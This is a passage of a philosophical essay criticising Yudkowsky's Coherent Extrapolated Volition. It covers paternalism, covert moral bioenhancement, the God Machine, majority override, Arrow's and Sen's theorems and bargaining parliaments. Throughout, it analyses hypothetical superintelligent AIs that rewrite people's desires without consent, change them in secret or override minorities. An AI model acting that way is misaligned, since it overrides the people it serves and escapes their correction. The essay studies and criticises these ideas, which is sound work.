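John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A *soft* paternalist would let a bystander hold him long enough to find out whether he knows it is unsafe. If he does and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the bystander must let go. A *hard* paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to keep holding him. When a person isn't choosing fully voluntarily, Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism allows others to step in by giving him information or pointing out a flaw in his reasoning. They must respect any voluntary choice he then makes.

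Paternalists also disagree about which mistakes they may correct. *Weak* paternalists interfere only with mistakes about means. They would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believed he would float to the ground. *Strong* paternalists also interfere with ends they consider mistaken, so they would stop him even if he were jumping because he thought it was important to be spontaneous. They could also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she really does prefer the wind in her hair to her safety.

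Rewriting a desire goes further than any of these. The helmet law frustrates the motorcyclist, but she still loves the wind, and she can complain and campaign for repeal. If an AI removed her love of the wind, she would put the helmet on gladly and have nothing to complain about. A soft paternalist who looked only at her present behaviour would find nothing wrong, because she would be acting voluntarily. But soft paternalism lets the bystander hold the man on the bridge to find out what he wants, and an AI that rewrote the man's desires would be replacing them instead of finding out what they are.

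If CEV led people to change their desires only by giving them time to reflect, it would not be paternalistic. Giving them information usually isn't paternalistic either. But Yudkowsky wants the AI to withhold its reasoning because he thinks that seeing it would hurt people. If people have a right to know why an AI is reshaping their world, withholding that reasoning resembles the doctor's silence about the diagnosis.

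Altering background conditions can be paternalistic or not, depending on the reason for it. Most people would probably welcome an end to ageing, for example, but some would object. If the AI went ahead anyway, it would be overriding the objectors. This would be paternalistic towards them if the AI did it because they would be glad in the end, but not if it did it for everybody else's benefit.

Direct rewriting of motives varies even more in how paternalistic it is. Anthony consents by asking for help in caring about others, so helping him isn't paternalism. Fred hopes to be free of hatred but hasn't asked for help, so removing his hatred would serve one of his own ends without his permission. Ines understands the case against her ambition and has refused to have it removed, so removing it would be both hard and strong paternalism.

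The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition on which nudges exploit people's biases, in an easily reversible way, to steer them towards what they would choose "under idealised conditions". CEV also appeals to idealised conditions, but these can change people's goals, whereas nudges are supposed to help people achieve goals they already have, such as saving for retirement.

### The real self

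In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) distinguished negative liberty, the area in which others leave a person alone to act, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Berlin thought rulers could easily abuse the idea of positive liberty. People talk of mastering their impulses, as if each of them had a "real", rational self that ought to govern an unruly everyday self. A ruler can then claim to know what a person's real self wants, and bully the person on its behalf.

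Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them. He objected to the further claim that they aren't being coerced because, deep down, they have chosen it. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as his actual choice.

One of Berlin's targets was Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), which distinguished the *general will*, which aims at the common good, from the sum of what citizens privately want. Roughly, Rousseau thought the general will was what remained after the conflicting parts of citizens' private wills cancelled out. The community may compel a citizen who disobeys the general will, and Rousseau describes that citizen as being "forced to be free". CEV also goes beyond people's present wishes and acts on wishes that reinforce one another.

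Rousseau thought a new political community might need a different kind of person. He writes that the lawgiver who designs its institutions must feel capable of "changing human nature", but he gives the lawgiver no power to enact the design. The citizens must vote on it freely, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it expresses the general will rather than just the lawgiver's own. CEV's starting procedure requires no such vote, which makes it less cautious than Rousseau's in this respect.

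Yudkowsky replies to the charge of impersonation that extrapolation starts from the person's own standards and must climb "from the foothills of your current self". The AI asks what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, models a Fred who is wiser in that sense, and asks the wiser Fred the same question, keeping track of the growing distance from the present Fred. A dictator who announces what Fred's real self wants follows no such procedure. Yudkowsky also denies that CEV has moral authority, so an AI that overruled Ines would not have to pretend that she had chosen to be overruled.

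His reply works better for the first step than for later ones. Suppose Ines wishes she didn't sulk for days after losing a race. An Ines who sulked less might find rankings a little silly and wish she could ignore them. An Ines who ignored rankings might notice how much time training takes from her friends, and wish she no longer wanted to race. Nobody has imposed a standard from outside, but after the first step the standards belong to versions of Ines that the procedure has created. The actual Ines made only the first wish, and she might welcome help with the sulking but be appalled by where it led.

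Berlin also rejected the belief that all genuine goods are compatible, which had encouraged people to think that everyone's rational selves must agree. Yudkowsky doesn't assume such agreement. He accepts that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and says the AI must not force an answer if so. This protects people when their idealised selves disagree, but it doesn't protect Ines if she objects to something the idealised selves all agree on.

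### Yudkowsky's own limits

Yudkowsky thinks someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. But he doesn't think an AI can simply obey whoever is giving the orders. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie, and Fred makes a dangerous wish. The genie tries to explain the danger, Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet".

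A decent genie would therefore sometimes have to overrule Fred, but it could do so by refusing his wish. Fred could not have fulfilled the wish alone, so a refusal would leave him no worse off than before he had a genie. He would still want the same thing, and could argue about it or wait. Making him stop wanting it would interfere with him much more than was needed to avoid the danger. The example is a good argument against blind obedience, but it doesn't justify changing what Fred wants.

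Yudkowsky also hopes that the AI will do fairly little. He guesses that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. Such first aid would need less detailed predictions. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people in favour of some measure. That could be good enough for deflecting an asteroid, but it wouldn't show whether Ines was among them, so it would be a poor basis for changing her. But the restriction to first aid is only a guess about what humanity would want, and CEV doesn't impose it.

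Yudkowsky's rule that humanity's remote future selves may warn more easily than they may command, which he illustrates with the cheesecakes, would have been a firmer safeguard. He wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to "listen carefully for 'no'". This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken warning usually removes one option and lets people reconsider later, whereas a mistaken command may commit everyone to a single course.

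A command can be rephrased as a warning, though. An AI could describe abolishing ambition as preventing the misery that ambition causes. Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem by asking how narrow a range of futures the AI is ruling out or steering towards. Preventing a particular nuclear war rules out a narrow range, whereas preventing anyone from ever being ambitious rules out most of the futures people now expect, so it would count as steering whatever the AI called it. But he doesn't explain how to measure these ranges, and some cases, such as a rule that no child may grow up enjoying cruelty, could be classified either way.

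The larger problem is that Yudkowsky later made his rules of influence optional, so the AI would have to follow the asymmetry only if extrapolated humanity chose it. People would lack this protection at the start, when the AI makes the decision that shapes all the later ones.

Yudkowsky's reasons for removing the rules support a different restriction. He worried that features built in early are hard to remove later, and said that the initial dynamic should not begin with one-way steps already taken. Changing people's core desires without their consent is clearly such a step, because it removes the motive that would have led them to object. So he has grounds for forbidding the initial dynamic to do this, even if a later procedure could reconsider the ban. He would probably answer that every extra rule gives programmers another chance to make a mistake. But a mistaken ban would be easier to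 correct later than the changes it prevents.

Yudkowsky says he was once a "protected memory" libertarian who opposed even the smallest nonconsensual touch. By 2004 he was unsure, because eliminating all nonconsensual effects would remove much of human nature. People constantly influence one another without asking. But someone can usually avoid a meddling friend or argue with them on roughly equal terms, and could do neither with a superintelligent AI.

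### Compulsory moral enhancement

Philosophers have argued for years about *moral bioenhancement*, a less powerful way of altering people's motives that would use drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to make people behave better. Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, and that traditional moral education is probably not enough to ensure that nobody does.

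Persson and Savulescu first argued in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective form of it. They said that causing great harm is easier than doing equally great good, and that science is making it possible for a few people to kill millions. A large population will include some people who want to, even if they are a tiny fraction of humanity. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, they compared compulsory enhancement to education or fluoride in the water, and defended compulsion on the grounds that the people who most need enhancement are the least likely to choose it. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes that their more recent work has moved away from compulsion.

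Changing a person's motives to protect other people isn't strictly paternalism. It still raises the question of whether anyone may change a person's motives without consent, and protecting others is a stronger reason for doing so than the person's own good.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2010) disputes the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in minutes, and that hardly anyone can save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answers that a passenger who tackled a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved all 290 people aboard. But the passenger could save them only because someone else was trying to kill them. The example shows that rescues can be quick, but not that people can do good on that scale whenever they like.

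Harris is more convincing about the difficulty of choosing which motives to weaken. Racial hatred usually involves false beliefs, which education can correct. Strong aversions can also be part of morality. Someone who felt no aversion to a man who had tortured her child would not be a better person for it. A drug that reduced hostility in general might therefore damage people's love and sense of justice.

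Harris's best-known objection is that removing people's freedom to do wrong would also remove virtue, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must." This is the freedom Milton's God describes in *Paradise Lost* when he says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that they want to strengthen people's capacity to respond to moral reasons. Someone may know that she ought to help the poor but feel too little sympathy to do it. More sympathy would help her act on her own judgement, but she could still decide not to. They suggest that women generally have more of this capacity than men, yet nobody thinks women are less free. Tom Douglas makes a similar point in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. A powerful new desire to give to charity might restrict a person's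 true self, but a treatment that reduced her temptation to act against her sincere judgements seems different.

This is a good defence of enhancement for people like Anthony, who already accept the judgement the treatment would help them follow. It gives much less support to compulsion. The contented sociopath doesn't think he ought to care about others, so giving him sympathy would not help him overcome a temptation.

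### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu also defend a more extreme way of preventing wrongdoing, which they introduced in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012). They imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape, and it makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. People can still commit lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion.

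Persson and Savulescu support their view with a case based on Harry Frankfurt's work. In it, a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you began to decide wrongly. You decide rightly for your own reasons, so the mechanism never operates. You seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else, although you could not have chosen otherwise. Persson and Savulescu accept that such a device is not moral enhancement, because it takes away the ability to do wrong without improving a person's motives.

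Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If an official secretly cancelled his passport, he would lose the freedom to travel even if he never left home. Many seriously ill people keep enough painkillers to end their lives if they need to. If the God Machine replaced the pills with sugar, those people would lose something important even if they died without ever wanting to use the pills. Harris would also lose something if the machine erased his Italian while he slept, even if he never had reason to speak it again.

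These examples show that the machine would deprive everyone of a freedom, but Persson and Savulescu can accept that. They already say that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, but argue that preventing murder and torture justifies it. The freedom to commit murder is surely worth much less than the freedom to travel. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, also thinks that defenders of the freedom to fall still have to explain why the value of people behaving morally doesn't outweigh it.

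The more serious difficulty is controlling the machine. Harris imagines it deciding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arranging for all future children to be born without the capacity for either. The children would not know what they were missing. Harris had earlier asked how anyone would regulate the machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. But they would make some prohibitions and permissions permanent. If the assembly's members began to decide to change one of these, the machine would interfere with their decision.

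The assembly then couldn't do its job, because members who were content with the permanent rules could not tell whether they really agreed with them or the machine had changed their minds. Persson and Savulescu point out that democracies can make terrible decisions, and give Hitler's rise in 1933 as an example. This is a good reason to limit what a majority can do, but a constitution can set such limits openly and leave legislators able to think and argue against them.

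### Changing people in secret

The God Machine works without anyone noticing. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Parker Crutchfield (2019) argues that this secrecy would be an advantage in a real programme. He assumes that enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or lives not worth living. He argues only that if enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He imagines children receiving it with their vaccinations, without their parents' knowledge.

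Crutchfield treats enhancement as a public health measure and compares secret and open programmes by the standards of public health ethics. He argues that a secret programme is more likely to work because people can't avoid it if they don't know about it. The government also doesn't need to fine or imprison anyone for refusing, and rich people can't buy their way out. He admits that an open programme would be more transparent and might do more for trust and solidarity, but he gives these values less weight.

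Crutchfield even argues that secrecy is better for autonomy because it better preserves the authenticity of a person's desires. Someone who knows that the government gave her a new desire may find it hard to accept as her own. If she doesn't know, she can embrace it without difficulty. But this would mean that the more thoroughly an AI deceived Marta about why she no longer cared for her father, the more authentic her indifference would be. More plausibly, accepting a desire as one's own isn't enough to make it authentic.

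Austin-Eames (*Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, 2023) summarises a different objection from Zambrano (*Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, 2019). Zambrano argues that people who know about the programme can reject the values it gives them. Crutchfield replied that the programme would then be useless. Austin-Eames doubts that people could reject such values anyway, since someone who discovered that scientists had made her want to help her family would probably still want to. He thinks knowledge matters earlier, because only people who know about a programme can refuse to take part, even if refusing carries a penalty.

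Austin-Eames also asks how much safety the secrecy would add. He says that about 3% of people in the United Kingdom had refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021. Disguising it as a flu vaccine might have got them vaccinated too, but he doubts that this would have justified the deception and the risk of a disastrous loss of trust if the public found out. A secret enhancement programme would also need many people to keep quiet. That is a strong practical objection to a government programme, but it might not apply to a superintelligent AI that needed no accomplices. People would still lose any chance to refuse, and that would matter even if nobody found out.

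Crutchfield recognises that his argument can also be used against compulsory enhancement. If compulsory enhancement would have to be secret, and secret enhancement is unacceptable, then compulsory enhancement is unacceptable too. That seems the better conclusion, although Crutchfield later argued in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert. He is right that dangerous people are unlikely to volunteer, but that is a reason to watch or restrain them rather than to secretly alter everyone.

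### Safeguards and hard cases

An AI that may affect people's motives should at least get their consent before changing a core desire. Omar's case is difficult because his refusal may be a symptom of illness. He is in a manic episode, has never felt happier, and is giving away his savings. He refuses the drug that would end the episode, but last year, when he was well, he asked his doctors to treat him if this happened, whatever he said. Following that request is hard to reconcile with the rule that people can withdraw their agreement at any time. His doctors can reasonably follow it anyway, since he made it with this refusal in mind. If he had made no request, they would have a better case for freezing his bank account for a few weeks than for permanently changing his personality.

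Transparency can mean that people can see an intervention, know its purpose, or understand how it works. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cafeteria example, students can see that the healthy food is at eye level, but they may not know that it was put there to make them eat better, or that this works because people tend to take what is in front of them. Before an AI tries to change someone's motives, it should tell her what it would do, why, and how it works. Disclosure need not weaken the effect. One study of end-of-life care found that a default option influenced people just as much when they knew that someone had selected it as the default because defaults usually influence choices.

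A placebo is harder to disclose, because it may work only if the patient thinks it is a real drug. She could agree in advance that her doctor may sometimes give her placebos without telling her when. An AI could use the same arrangement for a treatment whose timing had to be secret, but not for a programme that people couldn't know existed.

Even a change that an AI can undo may have permanent results. Suppose Marta asks an AI to weaken her attachment to her father for two years so that she can finish a degree, and he dies in the second year. The AI can restore her attachment, but she has missed her last chance to be with him. The altered Marta feels fine and begs the AI not to restore it. She agreed only to a temporary change, so the AI has some reason to keep its promise to reverse it, but doing so would cause her terrible grief. Before making the change, the AI should have warned her about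 what she might lose while her attachment was weakened.

A right to opt out may not be enough. Suppose an AI offers to remove people's desire to outrank one another, and everyone accepts except Ines, who races. The AI leaves her ambition alone, but soon nobody wants to race her. It can't give her back her sport without making other people compete, and they are entitled to stop. It could offer the change to a few volunteers first, so that others could see what would happen to people like Ines before deciding. It could also help her find anyone who still wanted to race, but neither step would guarantee her a rival.

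Public health ethics also requires officials to use the least restrictive means that will work. A computer that could read a murderer's intentions could presumably warn his victim or lock a door without changing his mind. The choice is harder with a man who has twice tried to release a deadly virus and promises to try again. Guards could watch him constantly for the rest of his life, or an AI could remove his wish to release the virus in an afternoon. It isn't obvious which would intrude on him more. The danger to others justifies the guards whether or not he agrees, so offering to remove the wish instead would give him another option. If he prefers to keep it and live under guard, the AI should not change it.

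## How a majority could override a minority's values

A *majority override* occurs when a collective procedure imposes on a minority, or on its values, what the majority's idealised preferences favour. Guards may watch the man with the virus because he threatens other people, but most people with unpopular values threaten nobody. Ines, for example, only wants to race. She is safe from CEV as long as humanity's idealised preferences favour leaving people like her alone. If they don't, her safety depends on how the procedure combines her wishes with those of eight billion others.

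### Weighing strength as well as numbers

CEV depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them, and Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create. He gives no formula, but a simple one would multiply each group's share of the population by the strength of its wish and by how settled that wish is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this formula, 10% of people with a strong wish could block 60% with a weak one.

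| Group | Share | Strength | Settledness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would mildly like to end competitive sport | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Strongly want to keep it | 10 | 8 | 1 | 80 |
| Don't care | 30 | 0 | – | 0 |

The 10% win by 80 to 30. Arbital concludes from this kind of weighting that vegans need not seize control of CEV to protect animals. It argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could feed everyone, so a small group that strongly objected should be enough to prevent it.

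But this result depends on the 8, which means that each sport lover cares eight times as much as each opponent. Standard utility theory gives no way to work out that number, for the same reason that it gave no way to compare the two Martas. If the correct figure were 2, the sport lovers would lose by 20 to 30. An AI that could read brains would know far more about how people feel, but someone would still have to decide which states in different brains count as equal. The AI would also be comparing the feelings of idealised people, who don't exist.

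A possible solution is to put everybody's scores on a common scale by giving each person's set the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out numbers are. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) reports that earlier work found this the most promising way to compare rival moral theories. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, argues that this scaling would be disastrous for billions of people. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he imagines a man who wants exactly one future and considers all others equally worthless.

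Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is choosing among N futures, and an ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half. After rescaling, the gap between a good future and a bad one is 2 for the ordinary person and roughly √N for the fanatic. With ten futures, the fanatic's gap is about 3.3, so he outweighs one opponent but not two. With 10²¹ futures, his gap is about 32 billion, while the gaps of eight billion opponents add up to only 16 billion, so he would get his way even if everyone else thought his future the worst possible. A rule that gives weight to strong feelings can therefore let one fanatic control everybody, even though it can also protect a minority.

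### What rankings alone cannot settle

The AI could avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences by using only each person's ranking of the options. That leads to a problem the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people know all the relevant facts, have perfectly consistent preferences, and must choose what to do about the human desire to outrank others. They could leave the desire alone, raise future children without it, or remove it from everyone.

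| | Asha | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Leave alone | Children only | Everybody |
| Middle | Children only | Everybody | Leave alone |
| Worst | Everybody | Leave alone | Children only |

Asha cares most about freedom. Ben thinks rivalry does great harm but would rather not change the adults. Chen also wants rivalry gone, but dreads a world in which ambitious adults push around a generation that cannot compete with them.

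Two of the three prefer leaving people alone to changing only the children, two prefer changing only the children to changing everybody, and two prefer changing everybody to leaving people alone. Whoever sets the order of voting therefore decides the result. If the first vote is between leaving people alone and changing only the children, leaving people alone wins but then loses to changing everybody. If the first vote is between the two kinds of change, changing only the children wins but then loses to leaving people alone. Nobody is ignorant or confused, so further idealisation may not help. Newberry and Ord call such cycles a major theoretical problem for methods based on voting.

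Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is general. An early review reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022) states the problem of his *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which was to derive a "social ordering" of the options from the individual ones. Arrow wanted a method that would turn any combination of consistent individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking. He also required that:

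- if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too;
- the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's preferences always prevail.

With at least two people, a finite population and three or more options, no method can meet all of these requirements.

CEV can escape Arrow's theorem in two ways. It can use strength of preference, which Arrow's method ignores, but that requires the comparisons above. It can also leave some options unranked, as it would where humanity wanted nothing coherent. An AI that ranked one option above another only when everybody did would satisfy Arrow's other requirements, but it would hardly ever recommend anything, because each person would have a veto. In the dispute about rivalry, it would recommend nothing and so leave everyone alone, as Asha wanted.

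Cederborg goes further, arguing that an individual already wants things before anyone extrapolates her, so a bad extrapolation can misrepresent her, but humanity has no single will until someone chooses a rule for settling disagreements. Different reasonable rules produce very different wills. This weakens Yudkowsky's hope of turning the choice of goal into a question of fact, because the rule the AI's designers choose will partly determine what humanity "wants" even if the AI makes no factual mistakes.

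Even a unanimous preference can conflict with personal freedom. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagines two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Suppose each man decides whether his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. The other man ranks reading it above nobody reading it, and the prude ranks nobody reading it above reading it himself. Together, these choices put the other man reading it above the prude reading it. Yet both men prefer the reverse, so the collective ranking is circular. Sen proved that no method of collective choice can respect unanimous preferences, give even two people one private choice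 each, and avoid such circles for every possible set of preferences.

The circle arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. Idealisation might make people less nosy, but a fully informed person could still care what the neighbours read. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen suggested that people who respect one another's rights may not want all their preferences to count. CEV allows for this, because it takes account of which desires people want included in their volition. But Ines would then rely on other people to exclude their wishes about her.

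### Whether knowledge makes wishes converge

These conflicts would matter less if idealised people mostly agreed. Yudkowsky thinks many disagreements come from mistaken beliefs, poor reasoning, or unwanted impulses, and that extrapolation would reduce these. He also thinks that love adds up across a population while hatred cancels out. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other "like the photons in a laser".

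Hatred cancels out only when it is mutual and evenly matched. Majority override is most dangerous when most of the world despises a small sect that wishes nobody harm, because the hatred then adds up just as love would.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends convergence on other grounds. He argues that fully rational people would come to share the desires that matter to morality, and he sees encouraging evidence in the agreement that moral argument has already produced on issues such as slavery. Sharon Street replies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that someone could have strange or horrible values and be perfectly coherent. For example, she imagines an idealised Caligula who cares only about torturing others and whose reasoning contains no mistake for reflection to expose. Learning more can also divide people who used to agree. If two cooks who have always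 boiled lobsters alive learn that lobsters feel pain, it may matter to only one of them.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubts convergence because any prediction of humanity's future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. This is a good reason to expect CEV to do little, but it doesn't show that CEV would do harm, since the AI is supposed to wait when its forecasts are too spread out. Yudkowsky's remedy for disagreement seems riskier. If wishes fail to cohere, he would let the AI extrapolate further or evaluate the clauses in a different order, provided it tried only a few variations. Each new attempt gives the AI another chance to find an agreement that exists under only one version of the procedure.

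People may not need to agree, though. Sarma (2017) points out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples. An AI that made resources plentiful could satisfy many conflicting wishes at once. But a commenter on Arbital observes that people also have preferences about what happens outside their own lives. More apples won't satisfy someone who wants nobody to eat them, just as more swimming pools won't satisfy a majority that wants nobody to care about winning.

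### The majorities that CEV permits

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only a fifth of people care about niceness, and that these people's deeds are famous because everyone enjoys hearing about them. The other 80% would not vote to make themselves miserable, but they might pass a rule that lets anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The rule would not harm the voters, so only the 20% would object. The majority might also rewrite the initial dynamic to count only themselves, or ensure that the 20% grew up selfish too.

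Yudkowsky considers it dangerous to adjust the procedure to prevent this, because the programmers might forbid something that made more sense than they realised. The unmodified procedure might also extrapolate far enough to reach a kinder humanity, in which case they would have overridden its self-determination needlessly. The programmers may refuse to run CEV if they dislike the outcome it is heading towards, but they may not steer it. If CEV failed, they could try a different basis, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. He would allow about three attempts, because someone who tried sixteen would in effect be choosing the answer themselves.

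Arbital later described a harder version of the problem, called "selfish bastards". It supposes that 90% of humanity, under any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could own and hurt artificial people. The AI's builders belong to the other 10% and object strongly. Weighting preferences by strength doesn't protect the artificial people, because the 90% would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their preference would still outweigh the objection. The builders also can't argue that fairness obliges them to hand over control, since that would hardly be fair to the artificial people.

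Arbital's answer is a fallback in case extrapolated versions of the project's contributors rejected the first result. The AI would then extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Anyone who objected to this exclusion would be asking others to consider a motive that disregards them.

The fallback is a substantial concession. In 2004 Yudkowsky refused to let programmers choose which emotions count as good, but under the fallback they would make concern for others a condition of influence. That condition is easy to defend when the alternative is slavery. It does not protect Ines, however, because ninety per cent of humanity might want to remove her ambition in the sincere belief that she would be happier without it. Their concern for her would satisfy the condition.

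### The dispute over a bill of rights

The obvious way to protect her would be to write some rights into the initial dynamic. Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky prints with his replies, worried that CEV might let a majority coerce people. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from people who believe in them, and that if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share that belief, enforcing it would mean a minority had taken over. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of inalienable rights to have power over him.

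Rovner replied that he would want it to have power "not over me, but over themselves." Libertarianism, he said, is about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner wondered whether imposing it meant rewiring people's minds to make them libertarians or making them live in a society where they couldn't coerce each other. He guessed the second, and Yudkowsky said he meant making the choice on humanity's behalf.

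Rovner's distinction is stronger than this answer suggests. If a right protects Ines, the majority lose the power to change her, but they keep their own values and may go on disapproving of hers. Without the right, she may lose the desire around which she has built her life. Programmers have to make a choice for humanity in either case, but the two choices affect the losing side differently.

Yudkowsky is right, however, that programmers could easily draw the boundary of a private sphere in the wrong place. The selfish majority's rule about computers is a rule about private spheres. Someone who tortures artificial people on his own machine can claim that this is a private matter, and a bill of rights that protected property but not created minds would allow it. Programmers who wrote a long list of rights would probably make some such mistake. A single rule against changing people's core desires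 without their consent gives them fewer chances to make one.

Rovner's preferred alternative would go further and give each person's extrapolated volition control over that person's own life from the start. Yudkowsky's main objection is that a collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. Separate volitions would have no way to revise the rules that divide people's spheres and govern how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right the first time. He also wants to leave open who counts as an individual, so that humanity could decide later whether to include chimpanzees. He admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. He chooses it because he isn't sure, and says he would start with individuals if an individual procedure could later become a collective one.

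This argument works only if people can still choose the individual stage after the collective one. If a majority made the minority selfish, the people who would have argued for individual freedom would no longer do so. Starting with the collective stage would then be irreversible too. A mixed procedure could keep most of the flexibility he wants by letting humanity collectively revise property, the boundaries between spheres and the list of who counts, but not change an unwilling person's desires in order to win the next vote.

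### Bargaining in a parliament

Bargaining might protect minorities without giving them fixed rights. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament for someone unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates trade support before voting. If egoism has a 90% chance of being true and utilitarianism 10%, the person might live mostly for herself but give some of her income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up everything else in exchange for that.

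An ordinary vote would let any bloc with 51% ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions, because every remaining vote for an option it hates seems to give that option some chance of winning.

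Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Forty of her hundred delegates favour pork pie because they count only human welfare. Thirty care about pigs but not clams and favour linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and accept only lentil curry, and the other twenty forbid only pork. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so the delegates would probably settle on it, although few of them rank it first.

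The earlier parliament of selves represented a single person, but Arbital also suggested using a parliament to weigh the wishes of different people. This creates a new danger because some people want to hurt others, whereas delegates for moral theories would rarely want to hurt one another. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Their delegates would vote for that punishment because they want it, not as a bargaining tactic, and the other delegates would give up a great deal to stop them.

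The figures in a note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 make the problem clear. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell that would be worth −100 to everyone else, and the other 99% want a good future worth +1 to them. If negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. The 99% can expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would rather have nothing, which is worth 0, so they would give the 1% every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to build hell.

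The worse the threatened hell, the fewer fanatics it takes. If hell is worth −*h* to everyone else, the fanatics reach this point when they make up 1/(1 + *h*) of the population. That is just under 1% for a hell of −100 and about one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, for a hell of −1,000,000. The fanatics could also demand actual suffering. If 1% wanted a hell of −10,000, the lottery would be worth −99.01 to everyone else, so they would accept a certain −99, which is almost as bad as the hell in the original example.

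Commenters on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* replied that perhaps nobody would remain a fanatic after enough reflection, or that fanatics may be too rare to matter. But as the figures show, rarity offers little protection when the harm has no limit. A better reply is that future minds might be able to feel joy as intense as their worst suffering. If hell were worth only −1, the 99% could expect 0.98 from the lottery and would have little to fear. But the commenter who suggested this wasn't confident of it, and the parliament would still favour whoever most wanted to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepts that Cederborg's objection is reason enough not to start from a random dictator.

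The random dictator is one possible *baseline*, or disagreement point: what happens if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain why it matters so much. No party will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than the baseline, and a party that has little to gain from a deal is in a stronger position. They use a version of John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the option that maximises

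∏ (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is what the option is worth to party *i*, *d*ᵢ is what the baseline is worth to that party, and *p*ᵢ is the party's weight. When the parties are moral theories, the weight is the theory's probability, but for groups of people it could be each group's share of the population.

Suppose the two groups are dividing the world's resources. Each values owning everything at 1 and owning any fraction at that fraction, and the 1% would enjoy hell exactly as much as owning everything. The formula then gives each group its baseline plus a share of the remaining gains proportional to its size, up to a maximum of all the resources.

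| If they fail to agree | Worth to the 99% | Worth to the 1% | Share the 1% receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1% |
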